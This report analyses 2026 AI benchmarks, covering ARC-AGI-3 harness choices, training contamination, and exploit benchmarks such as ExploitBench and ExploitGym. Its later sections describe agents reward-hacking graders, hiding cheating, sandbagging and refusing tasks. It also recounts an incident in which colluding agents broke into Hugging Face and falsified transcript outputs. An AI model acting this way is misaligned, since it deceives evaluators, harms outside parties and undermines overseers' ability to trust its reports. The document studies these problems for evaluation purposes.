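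ARC Prize is inconsistent about which set is harder. Its technical report says the public games are easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy says they are harder and that ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the technical report, although a gap of that size could be chance. Until ARC Prize resolves this, nobody can convert a public score into a semi-private one by adding or subtracting a few points.

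### Coaching and vendor software on ExploitBench

ExploitBench's design includes a harness comparison. Lee and Brumley ran every model in a plain common harness and again with automatic coaching. They ran GPT-5.5 a third time in Codex.

The coaching consists of three kinds of message. If the model goes fifty turns without submitting anything for grading, the harness prompts it to submit what it has. When 75% of the turns are gone, the harness displays how many remain and prompts the model to consolidate its best result. If the model stops early, the harness prompts it to continue. None of the messages contains a hint about the flaw.

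For GPT-5.5, the three set-ups gave these results, counting the flaws out of 41 on which it reached each stage in at least one of three runs:

| Set-up | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran chosen code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| With coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

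Coaching helped GPT-5.5 most in the middle of the range, raising its count of what Lee and Brumley call engine primitives from 13 to 22. The same messages halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's count, from 16 to 8. With coaching, Gemini also triggered fewer flaws, 11 compared with 23, and reached the faulty code less often. But failures in the connection to Google's service, which ended runs early, were about three times as common in Gemini's coached runs. Its lower score may be due more to those interruptions than to how well the model takes advice.

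With coaching, Claude Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but ran its own code on 16, down from 18. The drop of two could be chance. Lee and Brumley exclude coached runs from their headline scores because coaching also tests how a model responds to instructions in the middle of a task, which would be hard to separate from skill at exploitation.

Codex mainly reduced cost. With it, GPT-5.5 reached roughly the coached level for about a fifth of the cost of the common harness, and completed one exploit that it had nearly finished without Codex. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in the common harness raised the number of working exploits from zero to 18, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness at the top of ExploitBench's scale.

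This is very different from ARC-AGI-3, probably because ExploitBench's basic harness already gives every agent a command line, a debugger and a place to save files, so it can keep records and run experiments. An agent in ARC Prize's Standard harness has only its notes. The comparison is limited because only one model ran in its maker's own harness, and that model could rarely get past the sandbox. A model that was already close to exploiting most of the flaws might complete many more exploits with a small improvement from the harness.

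### Time limits and mitigations on ExploitGym

Time limits are also part of the test conditions, and they affect some models more than others. Wang and colleagues gave two Claude models six hours per task on ExploitGym instead of the usual two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and then made almost no further progress. Mythos Preview had run out of time on 24% of tasks under the two-hour limit, and with six hours it showed no clear levelling off. The two-hour limit lowered the stronger model's score more, which made the gap between the two models look smaller than it was.

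Providers' safety filters for ordinary customers are another setting outside the trained model. OpenAI's default filters kept GPT-5.5 from making progress on any task, and in 88.2% of cases they stopped the agent before its first tool call.

Wang and colleagues took the tasks each model had solved with mitigations off and ran the model on them again with mitigations on. This changes the target instead of the harness, but the comparison still keeps the model fixed.

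| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Of these, solved with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with mitigations off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Mythos Preview's advantage came from ordinary programs and V8. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks with mitigations off and still solved eight of them with mitigations on, while Mythos Preview solved 12 and still solved three of them.

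The table probably overstates how much protection the mitigations gave. It includes only tasks that an agent had already solved, and an agent may fail a similar second attempt for unrelated reasons, so some decline was likely even if nothing changed. A second run with mitigations still off would show the size of that decline. This effect is unlikely to explain the fall from 54 to 3, but it could account for part of the fall from 157 to 45.

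### Which harness is the right one?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, by which it meant one with special strategies or tools. Some software still had to send the frames, store the replies and cut the history, and how it did this mattered a great deal.

The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that ARC Prize chose this policy because it wanted to measure how a general system copes with a problem nobody has prepared it for. A designer who knows the games can put human insight into the harness and raise the score without making the model better at anything else. ARC Prize also wanted every model to receive the same prompt and no tools, so that differences between scores would reflect differences between models.

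The first reason is a good argument against counting the Duke harness, but a weak one against counting retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI built for general use and which contain nothing about games. The technical report predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would move into providers' own services. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The technique began outside the providers' services and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

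The better defence of a standard harness is that it keeps scores comparable. When OpenAI published its experiment on Sol, ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. If each company uses its own memory system, the gap between two scores may come from the memory systems rather than the models. ARC Prize also can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it can't check what the agent carries from one turn to the next.

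But an identical interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A model that had learned to write everything in its visible replies would lose less. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the connection might explain part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

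OpenAI also argues that its settings match real use, because ChatGPT and Codex have them switched on. OpenAI has an obvious interest here, since it chose the settings, benefits from higher scores and ends its post by recommending its own newer interface to developers. However, ARC Prize also found a harness effect, at least as large, when it later tested Astra on games that OpenAI had not selected.

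Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the Provider Adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW writes that it relies on documented features any developer can call. TNW's description is more useful for judging the score because a paying customer can reproduce the conditions. Rivals can't attach OpenAI's hidden reasoning to their own models, but they can build equivalents, and ARC Prize's policy defines the Provider Adapter broadly enough to include them.

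Since September, ARC Prize has reported both scores and labelled them separately. According to its policy, the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard score compares models that all have the same bare interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test this way. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

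The Provider Adapter score is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether Astra can learn these games. The people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next and had no code interpreter. The Provider Adapter gives an agent something like that memory without the tools, so it matches the human test conditions more closely than the Standard harness or PRO-LONG does. The Standard harness is a reasonable test of an agent's skill at deciding what to write down, but an agent can be poor at keeping notes and still be good at working out rules.

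The Standard score is still the better guide for ranking companies' models, though it may be unfair to some of them. Astra's 99.9% can't show how far it is ahead of Opus 5 until Opus 5 has a score on the same games with its own maker's memory features.

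## Tests on tasks the models have not seen

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize had never published, so it can't have looked up the solutions. But unpublished tasks can still resemble ones a model was trained on, so how well a score predicts results on new tasks depends on the model's training.

### Answers, tasks and practice

Training can give a model an unfair advantage on a test in three ways. The training data may include the answers or the test questions themselves. It may also include thousands of other questions written to the same pattern, so nothing in the test is new to the model.

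| What the model met in training | ARC-AGI | Exploit benchmarks | Does a private test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Solved puzzles or recordings of winning moves | Working exploits for the same flaws | Yes |
| Tasks | The test puzzles or games themselves | Reports and patches for the same flaws | Yes, apart from leaks |
| Practice | Large numbers of generated puzzles or games | Exercises built from other flaws | No |

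A private test set keeps its tasks out of training data, but if the public tasks are built the same way, models can still be trained on generated puzzles that resemble the private ones. Such training could undermine ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize wants its tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and a score that comes from practice is poor evidence of that. The score still shows real ability. A student who has practised for an exam can answer its questions, and would probably do well on next year's exam if its questions were written the same way.

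### What Gemini's colour code shows

ARC Prize's main evidence that models had been exposed to its earlier tests is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being told it. In its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize infers that the model could recognise the puzzles from the layout of the numbers alone. ARC Prize also believes that leading reasoning models had trained on a dense sample of ARC-like puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally".

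The slip supports the first of these claims much better than the second. The colour code is the same in every public puzzle, so a model could learn it from a few web pages without practising on any generated puzzles. ARC Prize presents the slip as only one piece of evidence.

Nvidia's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with a small, 4-billion-parameter model that it trained on generated puzzles and then trained further during the test. This shows that practice on generated puzzles is at least feasible, but not how much each method contributed or whether any large developer did the same.

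### Private games unlike the public ones

ARC Prize responded by using mechanics in the private ARC-AGI-3 games that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The private games also require deeper combinations of ideas. ARC Prize published far fewer examples too. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are private.

This design makes overfitting harder to detect. When the public and private sets are built the same way, a model that scores much higher on the public set has probably overfitted to it. But if ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder, as the technical report states, even a model that has seen none of the games before should score lower on the private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the semi-private set could therefore reflect exposure to the public games, a difference in difficulty, or chance. Human completion rates for both sets would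 help distinguish exposure from difficulty, but ARC Prize's table of human plays covers only the public games.

In the 2026 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, teams can practise on public games, but hidden games decide their place on the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best open-source entries up to the end of June. The third-place entrant reports that checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. His framework could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but his best-scoring run had all these extra features switched off. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools made its agent worse.

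These reports are weak evidence that methods tuned on the public games often fail on new ones. ARC Prize gives no public or private scores for the entries, so the gap between public and private performance is unknown, and it doesn't say whether Tufa's tools also failed on the public games. The second-place entry included hand-written rules for choosing where to click, so such methods may sometimes help. All three entries used small open models, which makes them a poor guide to what Astra's training included.

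### Could practice explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3?

A developer who wanted to train a model on similar games would have much of what it needed. The public games show the format, and a program can check whether a player has won, as it can with a puzzle solution, so training on generated games doesn't require a person to grade them. But good games are harder to produce than good puzzles. ARC Prize's designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it.

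*ARC-AGI-3* describes training on lookalike games as a form of overfitting and reserves the official leaderboard for systems that haven't been specially prepared for the test. ARC Prize runs the harness itself, so it can enforce this rule there, but it can't inspect a company's training data. It promises only to discount gains from targeted preparation "to the extent possible".

OpenAI's public statements don't rule out that Astra practiced on similar games during training, or give evidence that it did. OpenAI writes that the two changed harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this does not cover the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as diverse datasets and the reinforcement learning only in general terms.

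Astra's results are evidence against it having already known the games. Copies of the public games would not have prepared it for nearly every private one. Its score was also much lower when the harness discarded its reasoning between turns. An agent that already knew the rules should lose much less by forgetting what it had worked out during play.

But practice could have taught Astra how to investigate such games without teaching it the rules of any of them. It might have learned to try each key once, watch what changes and expect an easy first level. An agent with these habits would still need its memory. ARC Prize can't apply the check that exposed Gemini's knowledge of the colour code to Astra's best score, because it can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

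Practice on enough different games is hard to tell apart from the ability the test is meant to measure. If a model has played thousands of games and can then learn almost any new one as quickly as a person, it has acquired a general skill, at least for games of this format. All ARC-AGI-3 games share a grid, a palette and a small set of controls. Testing models on games that are equally hard for people but have a different display and controls would show how far the skill extends. Until somebody runs such a test or OpenAI describes the training data, practice remains a plausible cause of part of the rise, and nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

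### How much a model could know about ExploitBench's flaws

ExploitBench has no private set of tasks. The 41 software flaws it uses were public before the benchmark was created, and Lee and Brumley acknowledge that write-ups of them exist. They have also published the benchmark's code, its test environments and the transcripts of the publicly available models. Those transcripts probably include GPT-5.5's one complete exploit. If they do, a model trained later could have seen a full answer to at least one task.

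Developers could also train models on the tasks themselves. Lee and Brumley recommend their grader as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning, because it gives the same verdict every time, and they note that they don't withhold any flaws from training. This is reasonable for improving a model, but it means a high score from a later model needs support from other tests. No developer has reported training on the 41 flaws.

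Lee and Brumley argue that their grader at least doesn't reward memorisation, because memory is rearranged between rounds and any address copied from a write-up stops working. In the main runs, they found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. When agents controlled memory successfully, the transcripts showed them reading the patch, identifying what it fixed and building on that. Lee and Brumley conclude that the agents were recalling techniques, as a human specialist would, rather than whole exploits. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

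The argument holds for copied addresses but not for a well-written exploit that finds the addresses it needs each time it runs, as reliable exploits have to do anyway. If a model had memorised such a program in full, it could still earn the marks after the memory layout changed.

One of Claude Mythos Preview's successes is better evidence against memorisation. The model completed an exploit by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed in private and rejected as too complex to work reliably, so it is unlikely to have found the route in a published answer. But this is one case out of 18, and it concerns Mythos Preview, not Astra.

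There is direct evidence that Astra used recall. OpenAI reports that in one task the model received the description and patch for a flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, with a later catalogue number, and used that one to run its code. The benchmark uses old versions of V8, which still contain flaws that people found and fixed later, so a model that remembers those flaws has several ways into an old version, even if it has never seen an answer to the task. OpenAI describes only this one case and doesn't say how many of the other 40 tasks Astra solved with similar help.

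### Flaws disclosed after training

Nobody can keep known flaws secret, so OpenAI rebuilt its test with newer ones. The test contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws from 13 stable Chrome releases, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (the date when its main training data ends). Astra's training could have included practice on older flaws, but it should not have included information about these 20.

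| Model | Public ExploitBench | Recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% at launch, 31.5% in a later appendix |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra, later in September. GPT-6 Sol is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers don't face, and gives 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. The 11.5% is probably the fairer figure for comparing the model's skill with Astra's. The turn limit also affects scores on the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that doubling the limit to 600 turns narrowed the gap between two of the company's models.

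OpenAI doesn't explain why Astra's score fell from 39.0% to 31.5% between the two publications. It may have run the test again or changed the settings. In both, Astra succeeded in roughly a third of its attempts to exploit the recent flaws.

The difference matters because the two columns use different measures. The public score is Cap Percent, which takes the best of five runs and gives partial credit. For the recent flaws, OpenAI describes a rate of full code execution and doesn't state the number of runs. The scores all fit ten runs on each of the 20 flaws. One run per flaw could produce only multiples of 5%, and ten is the smallest equal number of runs that can produce 5.5%, or 11 successes in 200 attempts. Cap Percent can't come to 39.0% on 20 flaws with 16 flags each, because the nearest possible values are 38.8% and 39.1%.

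If 39.0% is an average over attempts, a best-of-five score on the same flaws would be higher. For an agent with the same chance of success on every flaw, it would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ = 0.916

or about 92%. For an agent that always succeeds on some flaws and never on the rest, it would still be 39%. Astra is probably somewhere between these extremes. Mythos Preview's successes on the public set were concentrated: it typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the 18 flaws it exploited, and never on the other 23.

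The same reasoning applies to the score on the public flaws. To have even a 50% chance of exploiting all 41 within five runs each, an agent needs an average success rate of at least 56% per run. Astra's average could be much higher than that but still below 100%, so the drop could be much smaller than 61 points if both sets were measured the same way. OpenAI could settle this by publishing Astra's success rate per run on the public flaws.

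### Why the score fell

Memorisation is one explanation, because Astra may have known some answers in the public set and could recall other flaws in the same old version of V8. A recent version has far fewer known flaws to recall. Astra still found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The recent tasks may also be harder. The rebuilt test covers official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8, while the public benchmark runs V8 on its own. OpenAI warns that some of the recent flaws may not permit code execution, so the highest possible score is unknown. If only 15 of the 20 permitted it, Astra's 39.0% would be 52% of the maximum.

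Scores may also drop on newer flaws because less has been written about them, an effect that is easy to confuse with memorisation. Specialists have had years to explain the older flaws and the parts of V8 around them, so even a person who had never seen an exploit for an older flaw would find it easier to attack than a flaw from last month. If thinner documentation accounts for part of the drop, the lower score is more useful for judging risk, because attackers gain most from newly patched flaws.

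Testing on only 20 flaws adds uncertainty. If each flaw counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 39.0% runs from about 21% to 60%. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from about 3% to 32% if its score is 11.5%, and from 1% to 24% if it is 5.5%. Ten runs per flaw would make the result for these 20 flaws more precise, but would help little in predicting how the model would do on another 20. The intervals for Astra and Sol overlap slightly. Both models faced the same flaws, so comparing them flaw by flaw would be more precise than comparing their intervals, but OpenAI gives only the totals.

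OpenAI changed the age of the flaws, the target and the measure together, so its result can't show how many points each change took off the score. Recht and colleagues, by contrast, kept to the original method when they rebuilt ImageNet. To help separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI could choose 20 older V8 flaws from 2024 by the same rules, grade them the same way and compare the scores.

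### Whether Astra's lead survives

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell further than Astra's. Astra lost 61 points and kept 39% of its public score. Sol dropped 67 points, from 78.5% to 11.5% (using the higher figure for its score on unseen tasks), and kept 15%. Part of Sol's drop comes from losing partial credit, since its 78.5% could represent full exploits on only about half of the public flaws.

Memorisation of old flaws is unlikely to be the main source of Astra's lead over Sol, because the lead should then have shrunk on recent flaws. On the launch figures, it grew from 21.5 points on the public set to 27.5 on the recent flaws. With the later figure of 31.5% for Astra, the lead on recent flaws would be 20 points, about the same as on the public set. Astra also succeeded roughly three times as often as Sol on the recent flaws, while its score on the public set was 1.3 times Sol's. The size of the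 advantage is uncertain because the test included only 20 recent flaws.

OpenAI states that all three GPT-6 models use the same types of data and training. GPT-6 Sol, which is smaller than Astra, scored 81.7% on the public set, not very far behind Astra, but only about a sixth of Astra's 31.5% on the recent flaws. The two models evidently differ in skill despite similar exposure, although a larger model may remember more of the same data. A model can also score around 80% on the public set and have very little success on new flaws.

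Two other tests in the system card use material with little or no public record. In Sandbox Bench, a model has to find and exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so the models had almost nothing to recall. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each succeeded on one. The 95% intervals for Astra (about 27% to 65%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 1% to 22%) don't overlap. OpenAI designed and ran the test and has withheld the details while the maintainers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check the result.

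SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Its 262 tasks come from private programs. Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore doesn't always score as low on unfamiliar material as it did on the recent-flaw test, but reverse engineering is only one part of exploitation. The sample is also effectively smaller than 262, because the tasks are variants of just 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways, and working out one variant makes the others easier.

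## Audits of how agents earned their scores

Testing on newer flaws shows how well an agent's skill carries over, but not how the agent passed. In the ExploitBench task where Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used one it remembered, the switch is visible only in the transcript.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model earns marks in a way the test's designers didn't intend. An agent that attacks an easier flaw than the intended one still shows skill at exploitation, while one that copies a published exploit mainly shows skill at searching. An agent that tampers with the grader may be a capable attacker, but its pass is no evidence that it could exploit the flaw in the task.

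In its August 2026 technical report on a security incident, OpenAI gives an example from training. An agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It got access to the hidden original and copied it into its submission. The grader rewarded this, which made the model more likely to do it again.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated environment under explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

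### What a transcript can show

A transcript can show whether the agent studied the intended flaw, downloaded someone else's exploit or searched for the grader's files. Recall from training is much harder to detect, because a model that memorised an exploit can write it out without looking anything up, and the transcript may resemble the work of a skilled specialist.

Auditors have to compare an agent's actions with the rules, because relying on its own account would miss many cases of cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

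### ExploitBench's audit

Lee and Brumley mainly try to prevent cheating from earning marks. Early versions of ExploitBench let agents cheat by reading the grader's secret values from disk or by faking a crash, which they could do by exiting with the code a real crash would produce. The final design blocks both methods.

After the runs, a separate program searches the records for eleven kinds of problem, including access to protected files, attempts to write directly to the grader's results, and safety refusals. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Lee and Brumley also checked some transcripts by hand.

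For 615 runs in the main set-up, the program reported 21 high-severity findings and 444 medium-severity ones. In 19 of the high-severity cases, an agent had looked for information about the grader or tried to gain administrator rights on the test machine. In the other two, it had tried to write outside its permitted folder. Most of the medium-severity findings were the 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses. None of this behaviour earned credit, and Lee and Brumley didn't remove any runs because of it.

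The fixed addresses weren't necessarily attempts to cheat. The paper's typical example, 0x12345678, is an obvious placeholder that a programmer might leave in an unfinished draft.

The audit also seems to leave out the most important runs. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 flaws make 1,107 runs, but the audit covered 615, exactly the number for five models. Lee and Brumley mention matching their Anthropic results to an existing panel of five vendors, so the audit probably covers the five models from other companies, none of which achieved code execution in the main set-up. If so, the audit is good evidence that crude cheats don't earn partial credit, but it didn't cover any of Claude Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits.

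### ExploitGym's judge

In ExploitGym, a correct secret value counts only if the judging agent accepts that the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues report both counts:

| Model | Correct secret values | Accepted by the judge | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) |
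| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 (33%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 (64%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 (22%) |
| Total | 575 | 369 | 206 (36%) |

The judge's rejections widen Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, from 8% more secret values obtained to 31% more accepted successes. Some rejected attempts still took considerable skill. In a few, the agent decided the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for a new one.

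The GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes on the 58 attempts that experts had labelled. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two, both times accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. The experts labelled only whether an exploit triggered the intended flaw, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the judges recognise copied exploits.

For five of the models, both judges examined all 313 correct submissions. They agreed on 294, and human reviewers settled the other 19. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and only the Claude judge gave a verdict on those models. That judge had wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the sample. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, and removing them would not put it behind GPT-5.5.

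The two benchmarks protect against different errors. ExploitBench grades with fixed programs, which an agent can't sway by argument, but they check only what their designers anticipated. Lee and Brumley write that their checks match the intended skill by design and need no later filter. Astra's use of a remembered flaw is a counterexample, because the check for code execution tests what the attacking program did, not which flaw made that possible. ExploitGym's judge does check which flaw the agent used, but it can err, and it needs an accurate transcript. Using both methods would be better than using either alone, provided an agent can't produce the proof of code execution in some other way.

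### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents found another way to produce ExploitGym's proof. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing both models on ExploitGym. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also identified the benchmark as ExploitGym.

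*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

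OpenAI's July statement says the models were trying to get test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret values, so they could calculate the correct answer to any task without exploiting anything.

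The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper. Their reasoning shows that they expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject a calculated value, so they spent days looking for ways to make a calculated value look legitimate. Some early messages contained requests for material about the test exercises, which fits OpenAI's description. But a stolen solution would have been little use to an agent that already had the answer and thought its task was impossible, so the investigators' explanation fits the later attack better.

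The agents were wrong about how they would be scored. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated value.

It is unclear how many false passes the runs produced, if any. Many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The investigators think these agents had no chance to submit an answer. OpenAI says in its technical report that its internal version of ExploitGym remained disabled after the incident. The scores OpenAI published in September come from a later version of the benchmark, so they probably don't include these runs.

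### What the incident means for other ExploitGym scores

The missing judge may help explain why GPT-5.5's score rose from 13.4% in the original study to 25.95% in June. Its 210 correct secret values in the original study would have scored 23.4% if the judge had rejected none. If OpenAI scored its June runs without a judge, the difference in grading could account for most of the rise, and extra time for the rest. Astra's 42.4% could also include exploits of unintended flaws if OpenAI scored it the same way.

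Impossible tasks lower the maximum score and give persistent agents a reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models have given correct answers to at least about 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

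The incident also showed that transcripts can be unreliable evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, and subtler ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

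Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Because Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, they also couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their broad findings also rest on the messages themselves and on manual checks, but the details of individual agents' motives are less certain.

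The usual margin of error assumes that attempts are independent, but these agents shared discoveries, so one agent's discovery could change the results of hundreds of others. An agent that failed its ExploitGym task might also have helped break into a real company's systems, so its recorded failure could greatly understate what it could do as part of a group.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

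Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheating attempts as failures, 70% if they count them as successes, and 57% if they exclude them.

The choice can matter even more for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated it in three ways for GPT-5.6 Sol:

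| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though both are for the same model and the same set of attempts. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Leaving out the attempts flagged as cheating removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

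METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. Its standard method avoids rewarding cheating but assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated. Counting those attempts as successes assumes that Sol would have completed all of those tasks without cheating. Running the same tasks again with the shortcut blocked would show which ones it can complete.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

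Scores can also be too low because a model refuses tasks, which its training can lead it to do even with safety filters switched off. In the original ExploitGym study, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.4 solved about 6% of the tasks it didn't refuse, so at that rate it would have solved only about two of the 36 it refused.

Giving up early probably had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. This helps explain why Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor. Some of those conclusions must have been correct, given the number of impossible tasks, but others may have come from too little effort.

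A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It could report that a flaw is unexploitable despite being able to exploit it, and the transcript might look the same as an honest mistake. Testers can look for this by rerunning the task with a different prompt or different incentives. A success would show that the first score was too low, but not that the model had failed on purpose.

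The Hugging Face incident includes a clearer case of agents accepting failure. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could use the results to cheat. Any resulting failures reflect that choice rather than the limits of the agents' skill.

Refusals and sandbagging cannot have lowered Astra's score on ExploitBench, which was 100%. They could have lowered its scores on ExploitGym and on the recent V8 flaws, where it was far from the maximum. They could also have distorted its lead over Sol if one model refused or gave up more often.

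### What a published score should disclose

A percentage is much easier to interpret if the developer also publishes:

- how many attempts produced the required proof, and how many of those used the intended flaw
- how it scored cheating attempts, and what the result would be under the other rules
- who or what judged the attempts, and how often human experts disagreed
- how many attempts ended in a refusal, an early stop or a timeout
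- how many tasks may have no legitimate solution
- whether agents could exchange information or alter the records

The original ExploitGym study supplies much of this, including how many correct secret values the judge rejected for each model.

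## How the gains compare with those on other benchmarks

If models became generally more capable during 2026, their scores on other hard tests should have risen along with their scores on ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. Comparing the gains takes care, because the same improvement in a model can raise its score by one point on one test and fifty on another.

### Why steady improvement can produce a sudden rise

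Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task by 36 points. The final score alone would show almost no progress until the per-step rate passed 95%, and then a sharp rise.

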